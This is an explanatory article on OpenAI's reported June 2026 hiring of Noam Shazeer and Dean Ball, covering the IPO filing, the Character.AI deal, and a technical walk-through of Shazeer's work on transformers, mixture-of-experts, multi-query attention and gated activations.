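# OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer and Dean Ball in June 2026

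## What happened in June 2026?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and one of a few "frontier labs", the companies that build the most capable AI models. On 8 June 2026 it disclosed that it had begun the paperwork for a stock-market listing. Within ten days, Noam Shazeer and Dean Ball announced that they were joining the company. Shazeer co-led the Gemini models at Google and co-invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost every large language model. At OpenAI he would lead research on model architecture. Ball, a main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, would lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures.

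### The draft filing

An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the public. In the United States, a company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, before offering shares, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The SEC's *Investing in an IPO* explains that a company registers by filing a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The statement describes the business, its finances and the risks of owning its shares.

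The company can keep the S-1 private at first. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) lets any company planning an IPO submit a draft for the regulator's staff to review in private. In return, the company promises to publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which executives pitch the shares to large investors. The SEC releases its staff's comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to the law firm Linklaters. A company can therefore learn the regulator's objections, and drop or delay the IPO, before any competitor sees its accounts.

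OpenAI submitted a draft S-1 confidentially, then announced it in a short, two-paragraph statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It said it had not decided on timing. A listing might be some way off, because some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company, but the draft gave it the option of going public sooner. The second paragraph cited Rule 135, which lets a company give notice of a planned offering without making an offer to sell. The statement did not include accounts, a share price or a date.

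CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion. The Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) counted OpenAI as the last of three AI companies to move toward going public. Its closest rival, Anthropic, had announced its own plan exactly a week earlier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, was also planning to list. It is less certain when OpenAI sent its draft to the SEC. OpenAI wrote only "recently". Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* for the trade magazine CRN, reports that it filed in May and expected to go public later in the year. OpenAI's statement gives neither detail. Much of the coverage of the two hires described OpenAI as "IPO-bound", although in June it had only the option of going public, and in September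 its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026.

### Shazeer's announcement

On Wednesday 17 June, Shazeer wrote on X that he was leaving Google: "I'll be joining OpenAI and look forward to working with the exceptional team there." He called the decision to move on difficult and said he was "incredibly proud" of the team at Google and of what they had built together. OpenAI told its staff the same day, according to a report by the technology publication The Information, cited in the Chinese-language article *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*.

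Some accounts give 18 June instead, but only because of time zones. *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, was online at 10.51 a.m. on the 18th in Beijing, when it was still the evening of the 17th in California. The copy of the post in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) is also dated the 18th, which was the date in UTC.

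Altman replied on X that night that Shazeer was "one of the people I have most wanted to work with" since OpenAI began. He wrote that hiring him had "only" taken ten years and that he thought it would be worth the wait. Google told Reuters only that it was "grateful for Noam's meaningful contributions to Google over the years" (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*).

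Mark Chen, whom OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) introduced as chief research officer, welcomed Shazeer as head of architecture research, meaning work on the structure of a model as distinct from its training data, its computing power or the products built on it. In his post, which Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) reproduces in translation, Chen credited Shazeer's earlier papers with laying the technical foundations of modern AI. According to 龙, The Information reported that the work consists of looking for new architectures and continuing to develop the transformer.

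Shazeer did not say why he was leaving. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, a Fortune newsletter, Kahn (2026) thought money an unlikely motive for someone who was probably already very rich, but granted that shares in a company about to list might be worth much more than Google's pay. Current and former employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, described it to Kahn as bureaucratic and highly risk-averse. Huxiu also points to bureaucracy, reporting that after Shazeer returned to Google, his conversational products still had to pass reviews by several departments, which could take months. It adds that Google removed a contentious internal post of his and restricted his posting. These are all outsiders' inferences about his motives, though bureaucracy was also the reason he left Google the first time.

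### Character.AI and the $2.7 billion deal

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 as about its 200th employee, after dropping out of graduate school at Berkeley. He worked on search and advertising systems before moving in 2012 to Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. In 2020 he helped develop Meena, a conversational model that outscored comparable systems of the time. Huxiu recounts that Google did not release it because of concerns about the risks. In 2021 Google was also reluctant to release LaMDA, a chatbot system that he and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, helped build. Kahn adds that Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, calling Google too slow and too cautious to beat nimbler AI rivals.

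Late in 2021 Shazeer and De Freitas left and founded Character.AI, a chatbot start-up. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, which seemed to prove the memo right. Character.AI grew quickly. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its mobile app had more than 1.7 million downloads in its first week. But running the models was expensive, and the company came under pressure over the safety of its content.

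In August 2024 Google made a deal with Character.AI without buying the company. According to Quartz, which draws on Reuters, Google obtained a licence to the start-up's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, and the agreement required Shazeer to return to work at Google. De Freitas and part of the research team also moved to Google. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using its technology and license it to others, and the start-up remained a separate legal entity. The industry calls this kind of deal, in which the buyer mainly wants the staff, an "acqui-hire".

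According to The Decoder, Google wanted the people, specifically for their help with its reasoning models. The price is hard to explain as a payment for software, since the licence was non-exclusive and Google had its own, larger models. Google made Shazeer a technical co-lead of Gemini, and he directed the pre-training of a new generation of the models, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Dey and Cai describe him as a key figure in helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. However, Kahn found that by June 2026 Google's best released models were often outside the top five on public leaderboards, and The Decoder judged that its reasoning models had still not caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

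Shazeer stayed at Google for about 22 months after the deal. Kahn supposes that any commitment to stay under the deal had expired by then, and reports that Shazeer is believed to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Early in 2026, Character.AI, his former start-up, agreed to settle several lawsuits from families who linked its chatbots to suicides and mental-health crises among teenagers.

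No comparable figures are public for the move to OpenAI. Neither company gave the terms or a start date, as The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* noted at the time, and even the date of his departure from Google was unclear. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* has OpenAI "bringing back" Shazeer "in a multibillion-dollar deal", but this looks like a mix-up with his return to Google in 2024. Shazeer had not worked at OpenAI before, and the only multibillion-dollar sum in the reporting is the one Google paid. An unnamed executive at a Google Cloud partner told Haranas that OpenAI "must have a huge bank account" to hire such people, but the executive was guessing from the outside. The package may well have been enormous, though nobody outside the two companies could tell from the evidence available in June.

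### Ball's announcement

Ball announced his move to OpenAI on Thursday 18 June, a day after Shazeer's news. He told Axios first (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*), then wrote about it at length in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional (*That Untravell'd World*). On 6 July he would become head of Strategic Futures, a small new team working on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance. He would report to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Ball took up the post in July, according to a profile (*Dean Ball*) by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks movement between government and industry.

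Unlike Shazeer, Ball explained why he took the job. He had come to believe that frontier labs were a new kind of institution that would shape, and sometimes make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. He wrote that such ideas stayed "hopelessly abstract" from outside a lab, and he had been thinking for a few months about joining one when OpenAI asked whether the role interested him. When Axios asked why he chose OpenAI in particular, he cited the number of key breakthroughs it had made in recent years and the talent and energy of its staff.

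Ball also set the condition that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit what he published in the newsletter, on X or in a book due in 2027. He wrote that he could not have accepted the job without that independence, though he allowed for exceptions such as unreleased products and lawsuits involving the company. In a statement to Axios, Kwon said, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing." Ball stayed at the Foundation for American Innovation, the Washington think tank where he had worked since leaving government, as a non-resident senior fellow. Its leaders, Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, called the change closer to an expansion of the relationship than an exit.

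### Did OpenAI plan the two hires together?

On Friday 19 June, The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) said the hires "read as a deliberate pairing", with Shazeer for the frontier of the technology and Ball for the frontier of the rules, and that the timing "points to the IPO". Some circumstances supported this reading. Forty-two state attorneys general had opened an investigation of OpenAI within days of the filing, and in the week before the hires the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models under export rules. A company in that position has reason to want both a famous researcher and someone who knows Washington. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* also mentioned the two hires together.

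But the article's only evidence for linking the two hires is their timing, and statements from the people involved suggest the hires were separate. Neither Ball's announcement nor Kwon's statement to Axios mentions Shazeer, and Shazeer's post does not mention policy. The two men also joined different parts of the company. The head of research welcomed Shazeer, while Ball reports to the head of strategy. Altman described a ten-year pursuit of Shazeer, and Ball said he was approached after a few months of private thought. Neither account presents the S-1 as a deciding factor.

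OpenAI was hiring so many people that one could find many suggestive pairs among them. Haranas lists among the year's recruits Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, Denise Dresser, formerly chief executive of Slack, and Colleen Kapase, who had run Google Cloud's partner programme. OpenAI launched its own $150 million partner programme in the same week as the two announcements. The pairing is a journalist's reading, and the public record contains no sign of a joint plan. Altman or another senior leader may still have seen the two appointments as complementary, since nobody has published the dates on which the negotiations began.

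### Other moves in the same weeks

Several other prominent AI researchers and executives also changed jobs in June. Two days after Shazeer's post, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said that he was leaving Google DeepMind too and would join Anthropic. Google DeepMind thanked him and wished him well in a statement quoted in Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell more than 5% on Monday 22 June. Kahn attributed the fall to the two departures, but Fortune also reported a worldwide fall in markets at about that time, so the departures may explain only part of it. OpenAI lost Barret Zoph, its head of enterprise sales and a former vice president of research there, who left for the second time, five months after returning from the start-up Thinking Machines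 Lab, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia, the chipmaker, took on the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another co-author of the transformer paper. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* sensibly distinguished between these moves: Essential AI was an example of the consolidation expected among start-ups, Zoph's exit was unexplained, and only Shazeer and Jumper had gone straight from one leading lab to another.

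## What did Shazeer contribute to the design of language models?

When Mark Chen welcomed Shazeer to OpenAI, he named his work on the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and efficient decoding, according to Huxiu's translation. The papers behind this work appeared between 2017 and 2021, most of them while Shazeer was at Google Brain. They are old by the standards of this field, and any competitor can read them. All of them are about getting a better model out of the same hardware. Shazeer wrote some of the papers alone and others with as many as eight colleagues, so they support a more modest claim than Huxiu's headline, which called him the father of the transformer.

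### Attention and the transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. To predict the next token, it has to combine information from the earlier ones. Before 2017 the best systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step needs the result of the one before it, so a chip cannot process a long passage in parallel, and information from a distant word can be lost over many steps.

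*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that replaces recurrence with attention layers that compare tokens with one another directly. The number of sequential steps therefore stays constant however long the text is, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of its length.

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Roughly, the query describes what information would be relevant to the token, the key describes what information the token can provide to others, and the value is the information it provides. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results), which gives one score per key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive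 weights that sum to one. The token's output is the average of all the values, using those weights.

In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the query of "it" may match the key of "cat" closely, and then the new vector for "it" takes much of its content from "cat". In the part of the network that writes text, the scores for later positions are minus infinity, so that no token draws on words that come after it. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

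$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of a query or key vector.

Training depends on the division by √*d*. Suppose the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product then has variance *d*, so for *d* = 64 a typical score is about 8 in size. Because softmax is exponential, a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Nearly all the weight then falls on one token, and the gradients, which training uses to adjust the network, become extremely small. Dividing by √*d*, which is 8 here, brings the scores back to a size of about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these small gradients were why unscaled dot products did worse with long vectors.

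A single attention operation gives each token one weighted average, which makes it hard to capture separate pieces of information, such as the token's grammatical subject and a date from an earlier sentence. The transformer therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The original model had eight heads, each with its own learned matrices for turning a token's 512-number vector into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It then joined the eight outputs and multiplied the result by another matrix. Because each head is narrow, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

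Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. Their larger model scored 28.4 from English to German, more than two points above the best earlier systems. The smaller model scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight graphics chips. The systems it beat included Shazeer's own mixture-of-experts translator, published five months earlier, which had scored 26.03 with about six times as much computation.

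"Attention Is All You Need" has eight authors, who contributed equally and are listed in random order, according to a note in the paper. The note says that Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort to evaluate the idea, and that Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformer models. It describes Shazeer as "the other person involved in nearly every detail" and credits him with scaling the dot products, using several attention heads, and marking word order without learned parameters. Attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position.

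Shazeer's contributions were narrower than these credits suggest. Attention dates from 2014, and "Attention Is All You Need" acknowledges that dot-product attention already existed in the same form except for the scaling factor. Multi-head attention appears to be Shazeer's largest single idea in the paper. Uszkoreit proposed building a network around attention.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

Much of Shazeer's other work concerns the small feed-forward networks that sit between a transformer's attention layers and process each token separately. In an ordinary, "dense" network, every token uses all the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation per token. A mixture of experts has many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model can have more parameters without a proportional increase in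 computation.

The idea goes back to 1991, and a 2013 paper had already placed such layers inside a deep network. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) added a version that ran efficiently at very large scale. Its layer sat between two layers of a recurrent network called an LSTM; the transformer was not yet public.

The layer contains *n* experts, each a small feed-forward network, and a gating network that gives every expert a weight. For an input *x*, the output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

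$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

Most of the weights G(x) are exactly zero, and the computer skips those experts. The gating network gets to these weights in four steps. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert. It adds random noise to each score, with a second learned matrix setting the amount. It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity. Finally it applies softmax. As a formula,

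$$G(x)=\text{softmax}(\text{KeepTopK}(H(x),k)),\qquad H(x)_i=(xW_g)_i+\varepsilon_i\cdot\text{softplus}\big((xW_{noise})_i\big)$$

where ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution and softplus is a function that keeps the size of the noise positive. With four experts, *k* = 2 and noisy scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the first two experts survive with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do no work. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects. They specialise during training, largely by patterns of syntax and meaning.

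Left to itself, this arrangement tends to collapse. An expert that happens to win early gets more training, becomes better and wins even more often, until the same few experts handle almost everything. Shazeer and colleagues countered this with two penalties added to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. One adds up each expert's weights over a batch of examples and penalises differences between the totals:

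$$L_{importance}=w\cdot CV(\text{Importance})^2$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the penalty is zero when all experts have equal totals. Its strength is set by *w*. Experts with equal totals can still have very unequal workloads, since one may receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. The other penalty therefore evens out the number of tokens each expert receives. A count changes in whole steps and gives no gradient, so the team estimated it smoothly from the probability that an expert would still be in the top *k* if its noise were redrawn.

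Applying both penalties at moderate strength cut the busiest expert's load from 17.8 times the average to 1.14 times, and lowered the model's perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

Splitting examples among experts also made the hardware less efficient, because chips work best when they process many examples at once. If each example in a batch of *b* goes to *k* of the *n* experts, each expert receives only about *kb/n* examples. The team therefore kept one shared copy of each expert and sent it the relevant examples from all *d* machines in the cluster, which raised the number to *kbd/n*.

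On a standard benchmark of about a billion words, Shazeer and his colleagues compared models that used about the same amount of computation per word, with four experts active for each word. The model with 4,096 experts reached a perplexity 24% lower than that of comparable models without the large pool of experts. They also compared three larger models with the best published result. After the same number of passes through the data, the one that used the least computation reached a slightly lower perplexity than the published result, 34.1 against 34.7, with 6% of the computation.

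They then trained models with up to 131,072 experts on 100 billion words of news. Perplexity improved up to 65,536 experts, where it was 39% below the baseline. The largest model, with the often-quoted 137 billion parameters, did worse than that, possibly because it was too sparse.

In translation, the method scored higher than Google's existing neural system, by 1.34 BLEU from English to French and 1.12 from English to German. A multilingual version outperformed its dense counterpart in 11 of 12 language directions. The exception was English to Korean, apparently because training had repeated a small set of Korean examples too often.

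The paper has seven authors. Shazeer is listed first, but Azalia Mirhoseini and Krzysztof Maziarz are credited in a footnote as "equally major contributors". The other four include Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean.

### Switch Transformer

Moving the experts into the transformer took several more steps. In 2018 Mesh TensorFlow, a Google software library, replaced the transformer's feed-forward networks with mixture-of-experts layers, though without language results. In 2020 GShard, a system with Shazeer among its nine authors, used these layers for translation across 100 languages. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design. William Fedus and Barret Zoph shared the lead on that paper, and Shazeer was the third author. Zoph left OpenAI in June 2026.

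Their main change was to send each token to only one expert. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a token needs at least two, because otherwise the gating network has nothing to compare and cannot learn. This makes sense under their formula, because if only one score is kept, softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the score was, so there is no gradient from the output to adjust it. Switch Transformer applies softmax to the scores of all the experts before picking the winner. In the example with four experts above, the winner would have a weight of 0.64, which depends on all four scores, so the gating network (here called a router) can learn from it.

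Fedus and colleagues also merged the two balancing penalties into one:

$$L=\alpha\cdot N\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i$$

N is the number of experts, *f* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P* is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. The sum times N is 1 when routing is perfectly even, and would be N if every token went to one expert with full confidence. The team set α to 0.01, which was large enough to balance the load quickly without interfering with the main goal of predicting text.

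Each expert can also process only a fixed number of tokens, because the chips require the size of every calculation to be set in advance. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a safety margin of 25%, each expert has room for 160 tokens. A token that arrives at a full expert skips the layer and passes unchanged to the next. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

Fedus and colleagues compared their Switch models with T5, Google's dense model family from 2019. The basic Switch model used the same computation per token as T5-Base but had about 7 billion parameters rather than 0.2 billion, and they report training speed-ups of up to seven times. Their largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts, reached a given quality four times faster than the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL on the same computing budget. The advantage over the older two-expert routing was smaller.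 The best Switch setting took 62.8 hours to reach a set quality, while the best two-expert setting took 68.7 hours and the dense T5-Large took 131.1 hours.

A trillion parameters in a sparse model are not equivalent to a trillion in a dense one. After fine-tuning, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model scored 87.7 on a question-answering test, while a Switch model with a quarter of the parameters but about ten times the computation per token scored 89.6. The two had predicted text about equally well. Fedus and colleagues called the relation between parameters, computation and fine-tuned quality poorly understood. They also reported that the smaller model was sometimes unstable in training and that their remedies did not fix this.

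### Multi-query attention and the key-value cache

The "efficient decoding" in Chen's post refers to a paper that Shazeer wrote alone. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once because the full text is already available. When it generates text, it has to produce one token at a time, and each new query uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Recomputing these at every step would be wasteful, so the system stores them in a key-value cache.

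The cache saves arithmetic, but the processor has to load it from memory again for every token. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Shazeer put the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic at about *n/d* + 1/*b*, where *n* is the length of the text, *d* the width of the model and *b* the number of texts it processes together. Chips can calculate up to a hundred times faster than they can fetch data, so when the ratio is close to 1 the processor mostly waits. Processing more texts together shrinks 1/*b* but not *n/d*, which grows with the length of the text.

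Shazeer's solution, multi-query attention, keeps a separate query for each head but shares one set of keys and values across all heads. This reduces the problematic term from *n/d* to *n/(dh)*, where *h* is the number of heads.

The effect on memory is easy to work out for a hypothetical large model with 80 layers, 64 heads of dimension 128 and 2-byte numbers. For each token it stores a key and a value in every head of every layer:

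$$80\times64\times128\times2\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx2.6\ \text{MB}$$

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the second is the number of bytes used to store each number. A text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 262 GB of cache on top of the model's parameters, and every conversation needs its own cache. Using one shared set of keys and values removes the factor of 64, which shrinks the cache to about 41 KB per token, or 4.1 GB for the whole text.

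Multi-query attention reduced quality only slightly in Shazeer's tests. He trained translation models with eight heads and widened the multi-query version's feed-forward network so that both models had 211 million parameters. The BLEU score on the development set fell from 26.7 to 26.5. On the test set, the multi-query model scored slightly higher with one search method and slightly lower with another. On a language-modelling benchmark, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Models that instead used fewer or narrower heads did worse, with perplexities of 30.9 to 31.2. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and training speed hardly changed.

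The models were small and the texts were short, with only 128 tokens on each side in the speed test. Sharing keys and values reduced quality only slightly at that size, but the tests could not show whether the loss would stay as small in a model a thousand times larger.

### Gated activations, T5 and Adafactor

Shazeer's other solo paper of the period is three pages of results about the feed-forward network. The standard version multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first stage with two parallel multiplications and let one control the other. In the variant called SwiGLU, this is

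$$\text{FFN}(x)=\big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2$$

where Swish is a smooth function that suppresses most negative numbers, and ⊗ multiplies the two vectors number by number. One branch thus acts as a set of dimmer switches on the other. A sister variant, GEGLU, uses a slightly different smooth function. The basic gated unit came from Yann Dauphin and colleagues in 2016, and Shazeer's contribution was to try its variants in the transformer. Three matrices cost more than two, so he cut the hidden width by a third to keep the comparison fair. The logarithm of perplexity fell from 1.677 to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU, about 4% lower perplexity at no extra cost. He offered no theory and attributed the success to "divine benevolence".

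A gain of that size could easily have been specific to one codebase, as many published improvements to the transformer were. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many of these improvements in a common setting. SwiGLU and GEGLU lowered the final loss from 1.865 to about 1.806 at equal size and computation. Switch Transformer reached 1.775 with five times the parameters and slightly more computation. Several other designs, including the Evolved Transformer and the Funnel Transformer, did worse than the plain model.

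T5, the baseline model for these experiments, was a larger collaboration, with nine authors. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) treated every language task as producing output text from input text. To translate, the model receives "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to produce "Das ist gut." To classify, it writes the name of the category. One model and one training method could then handle all the tasks. According to an appendix, Colin Raffel designed the project, wrote the paper and ran most of the experiments. Shazeer contributed many of the ideas, including the text-to-text framework and the training objectives, implemented the base model and ran the final experiments with models of up to 11 billion parameters.

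Adafactor reduces the memory needed for training. The common training method Adam keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, which triples the memory a model needs. One is a running average of the parameter's squared gradients. Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, stored only the row and column sums of these averages for each matrix, and estimated each entry as its row sum times its column sum, divided by the total. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 then needs 8,192 stored numbers instead of 16.8 million. They also dropped Adam's other extra number. This made training unstable under some settings, which they fixed by limiting the size of each update. Translation quality was about the same as with Adam. Shazeer used Adafactor in his experiments on gated activations.

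Google Research's list of Shazeer's publications also includes Primer, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, with David So as first author. Primer used an automated search to find a more efficient transformer by changing the basic operations in the program that defines it. That work is close to the search for new architectures that OpenAI has hired him to lead.

### Which of these ideas survive?

The transformer and the mixture of experts are both still used in leading models, at least where companies disclose their designs. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes its models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers and cites the 2017 and 2021 papers for the method. It gives the original reason for the method, that a model's total capacity no longer determines how much computation each token takes in training and serving.

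Gated activations have spread even more widely, although their measured gain was small. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become a standard component of open models, including Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Google's open Gemma models use the GEGLU variant, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). Shazeer jokingly attributed the success of gated activations to divine benevolence, and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the reasons for it as poorly understood.

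Multi-query attention is now used mainly in modified forms. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023), written by a Google team without Shazeer, proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set of keys and values. With eight groups, the hypothetical model above would need about 33 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens, compared with 262 GB for separate heads and 4.1 GB for full sharing. The team found that quality was close to that of separate heads, at nearly the speed of full sharing. They also showed how to convert an existing model with 5% of its original training computation, so a lab need not train a new one from scratch. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 use grouped-query attention.

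DeepSeek used a different method, latent attention, which Kimi K2 also adopted. This method stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and derives the keys and values for all the heads from it. Both methods address the bottleneck that Shazeer analysed in 2019, but neither keeps his solution of a single set of keys and values shared by all the heads.

Other parts are no longer widely used. Within months, the transformer replaced the recurrent layers around the first mixture of experts. By 2019, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues had replaced the sine and cosine position pattern with learned adjustments based on the distance between two tokens. They also found that a transformer with separate halves for reading and writing worked best in their setting, but most chatbots since then have used only the writing half.

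This is a strong record for one researcher, and a somewhat unusual one, because so many of the changes were simple enough for others to copy in an afternoon. OpenAI could therefore use them without hiring Shazeer. By hiring him, it could hope to gain his judgement about what to try next. The most recent evidence about that judgement comes from Gemini.

### Co-leading Gemini

After the Character.AI deal of August 2024, Shazeer led Gemini's technical work with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*, which gives his title as vice president of engineering. Very little is public about how the three divided the work. Press reports name only one of his tasks, the pre-training already mentioned, in which he took part according to 智东西's *突发！谷歌Gemini联席负责人，被OpenAI挖了* (2026). Nothing in the technical record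 supports the claim, made in a popular comment on his move that Huxiu quotes, that he sustained Gemini single-handed.

The models Google released during his first year back were much better than their predecessors. Google launched its first experimental "thinking" model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, four months after the deal. Such models learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to do extra computation before they answer. By the summer of 2025 Google had built this ability into the whole 2.5 series. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 74.2%, compared with 30.5% for the older model.

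*Gemini 2.5* attributes part of the improvement to the architecture. It also reports considerable progress in keeping large training runs stable, which made the models much better straight out of pre-training. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer had left the problem of instability in large sparse models unsolved in 2021, and 智东西 reports that Shazeer worked on pre-training, so he may well have contributed to the solution. But his role is uncertain because work on the series could have begun before he returned.

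The same report also credits better data, more reinforcement learning and a new generation of Google's own chips, running in pods of 8,960 across several data centres. Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour, and much of the engineering effort went into recovering within seconds. The report lists Shazeer among its many contributors but doesn't describe what he did.

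## What has OpenAI's research gained from hiring Shazeer?

By early December 2026, almost six months after Shazeer announced his move, there was no public evidence of what he had done at OpenAI. A lab can hope to gain several things from such a hire, all of which a rival loses. Axios listed judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the power to recruit other sought-after scientists.

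### The public record since June

No paper under Shazeer's name, talk or interview about his work at OpenAI has surfaced, and the company has not credited him with any part of a released model. This doesn't show that he has contributed little, because leading labs now rarely publish how they build their models. The day after OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model, the technology newsletter Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Asked about the model's size and architecture, Brockman said the company was "not talking about the internal details and architectures". Shazeer could publish an idea within months of testing it when he was at Google Brain, but comparable work at OpenAI could go into a product without any outsider hearing of it.

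Recruitment should be easier to see, since researchers usually announce their moves. Axios noted in June that one or two key hires can lead to more, but no former colleague is publicly known to have followed Shazeer to OpenAI. The most senior people to leave Gemini after him founded their own company. His reputation may also put some people off. 龙 reports that he clashed with colleagues at Google DeepMind over his posts, including some that questioned the existence of transgender people and others that accused staff concerned about Gaza of antisemitism.

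### Which releases could he have influenced?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was already a standard of comparison for other labs' models by 9 July, three weeks after Shazeer's announcement. OpenAI's next big release was GPT-6 Astra, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) dates to 3 September. Brockman called it a "generational leap", but it came out eleven weeks after the announcement, too soon for Shazeer to have had much to do with its design.

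A lab has to settle most of a model's architecture before pre-training starts, because changing the number of layers, or how the model divides work among experts, usually means repeating much of the training. Further training and safety tests can then take months. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Labs have become faster since then, but Astra was far along by the summer. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, which relays an unconfirmed leak from August, says that OpenAI shifted computing power towards pre-training about nine months earlier, when it realised that Anthropic was ahead, and that it had just paused Astra's release. If so, the model was close to finished within two months of Shazeer's announcement. It was also, according to Brockman, the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics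 chips, and a newcomer is unlikely to have redesigned a run of that size in a few weeks.

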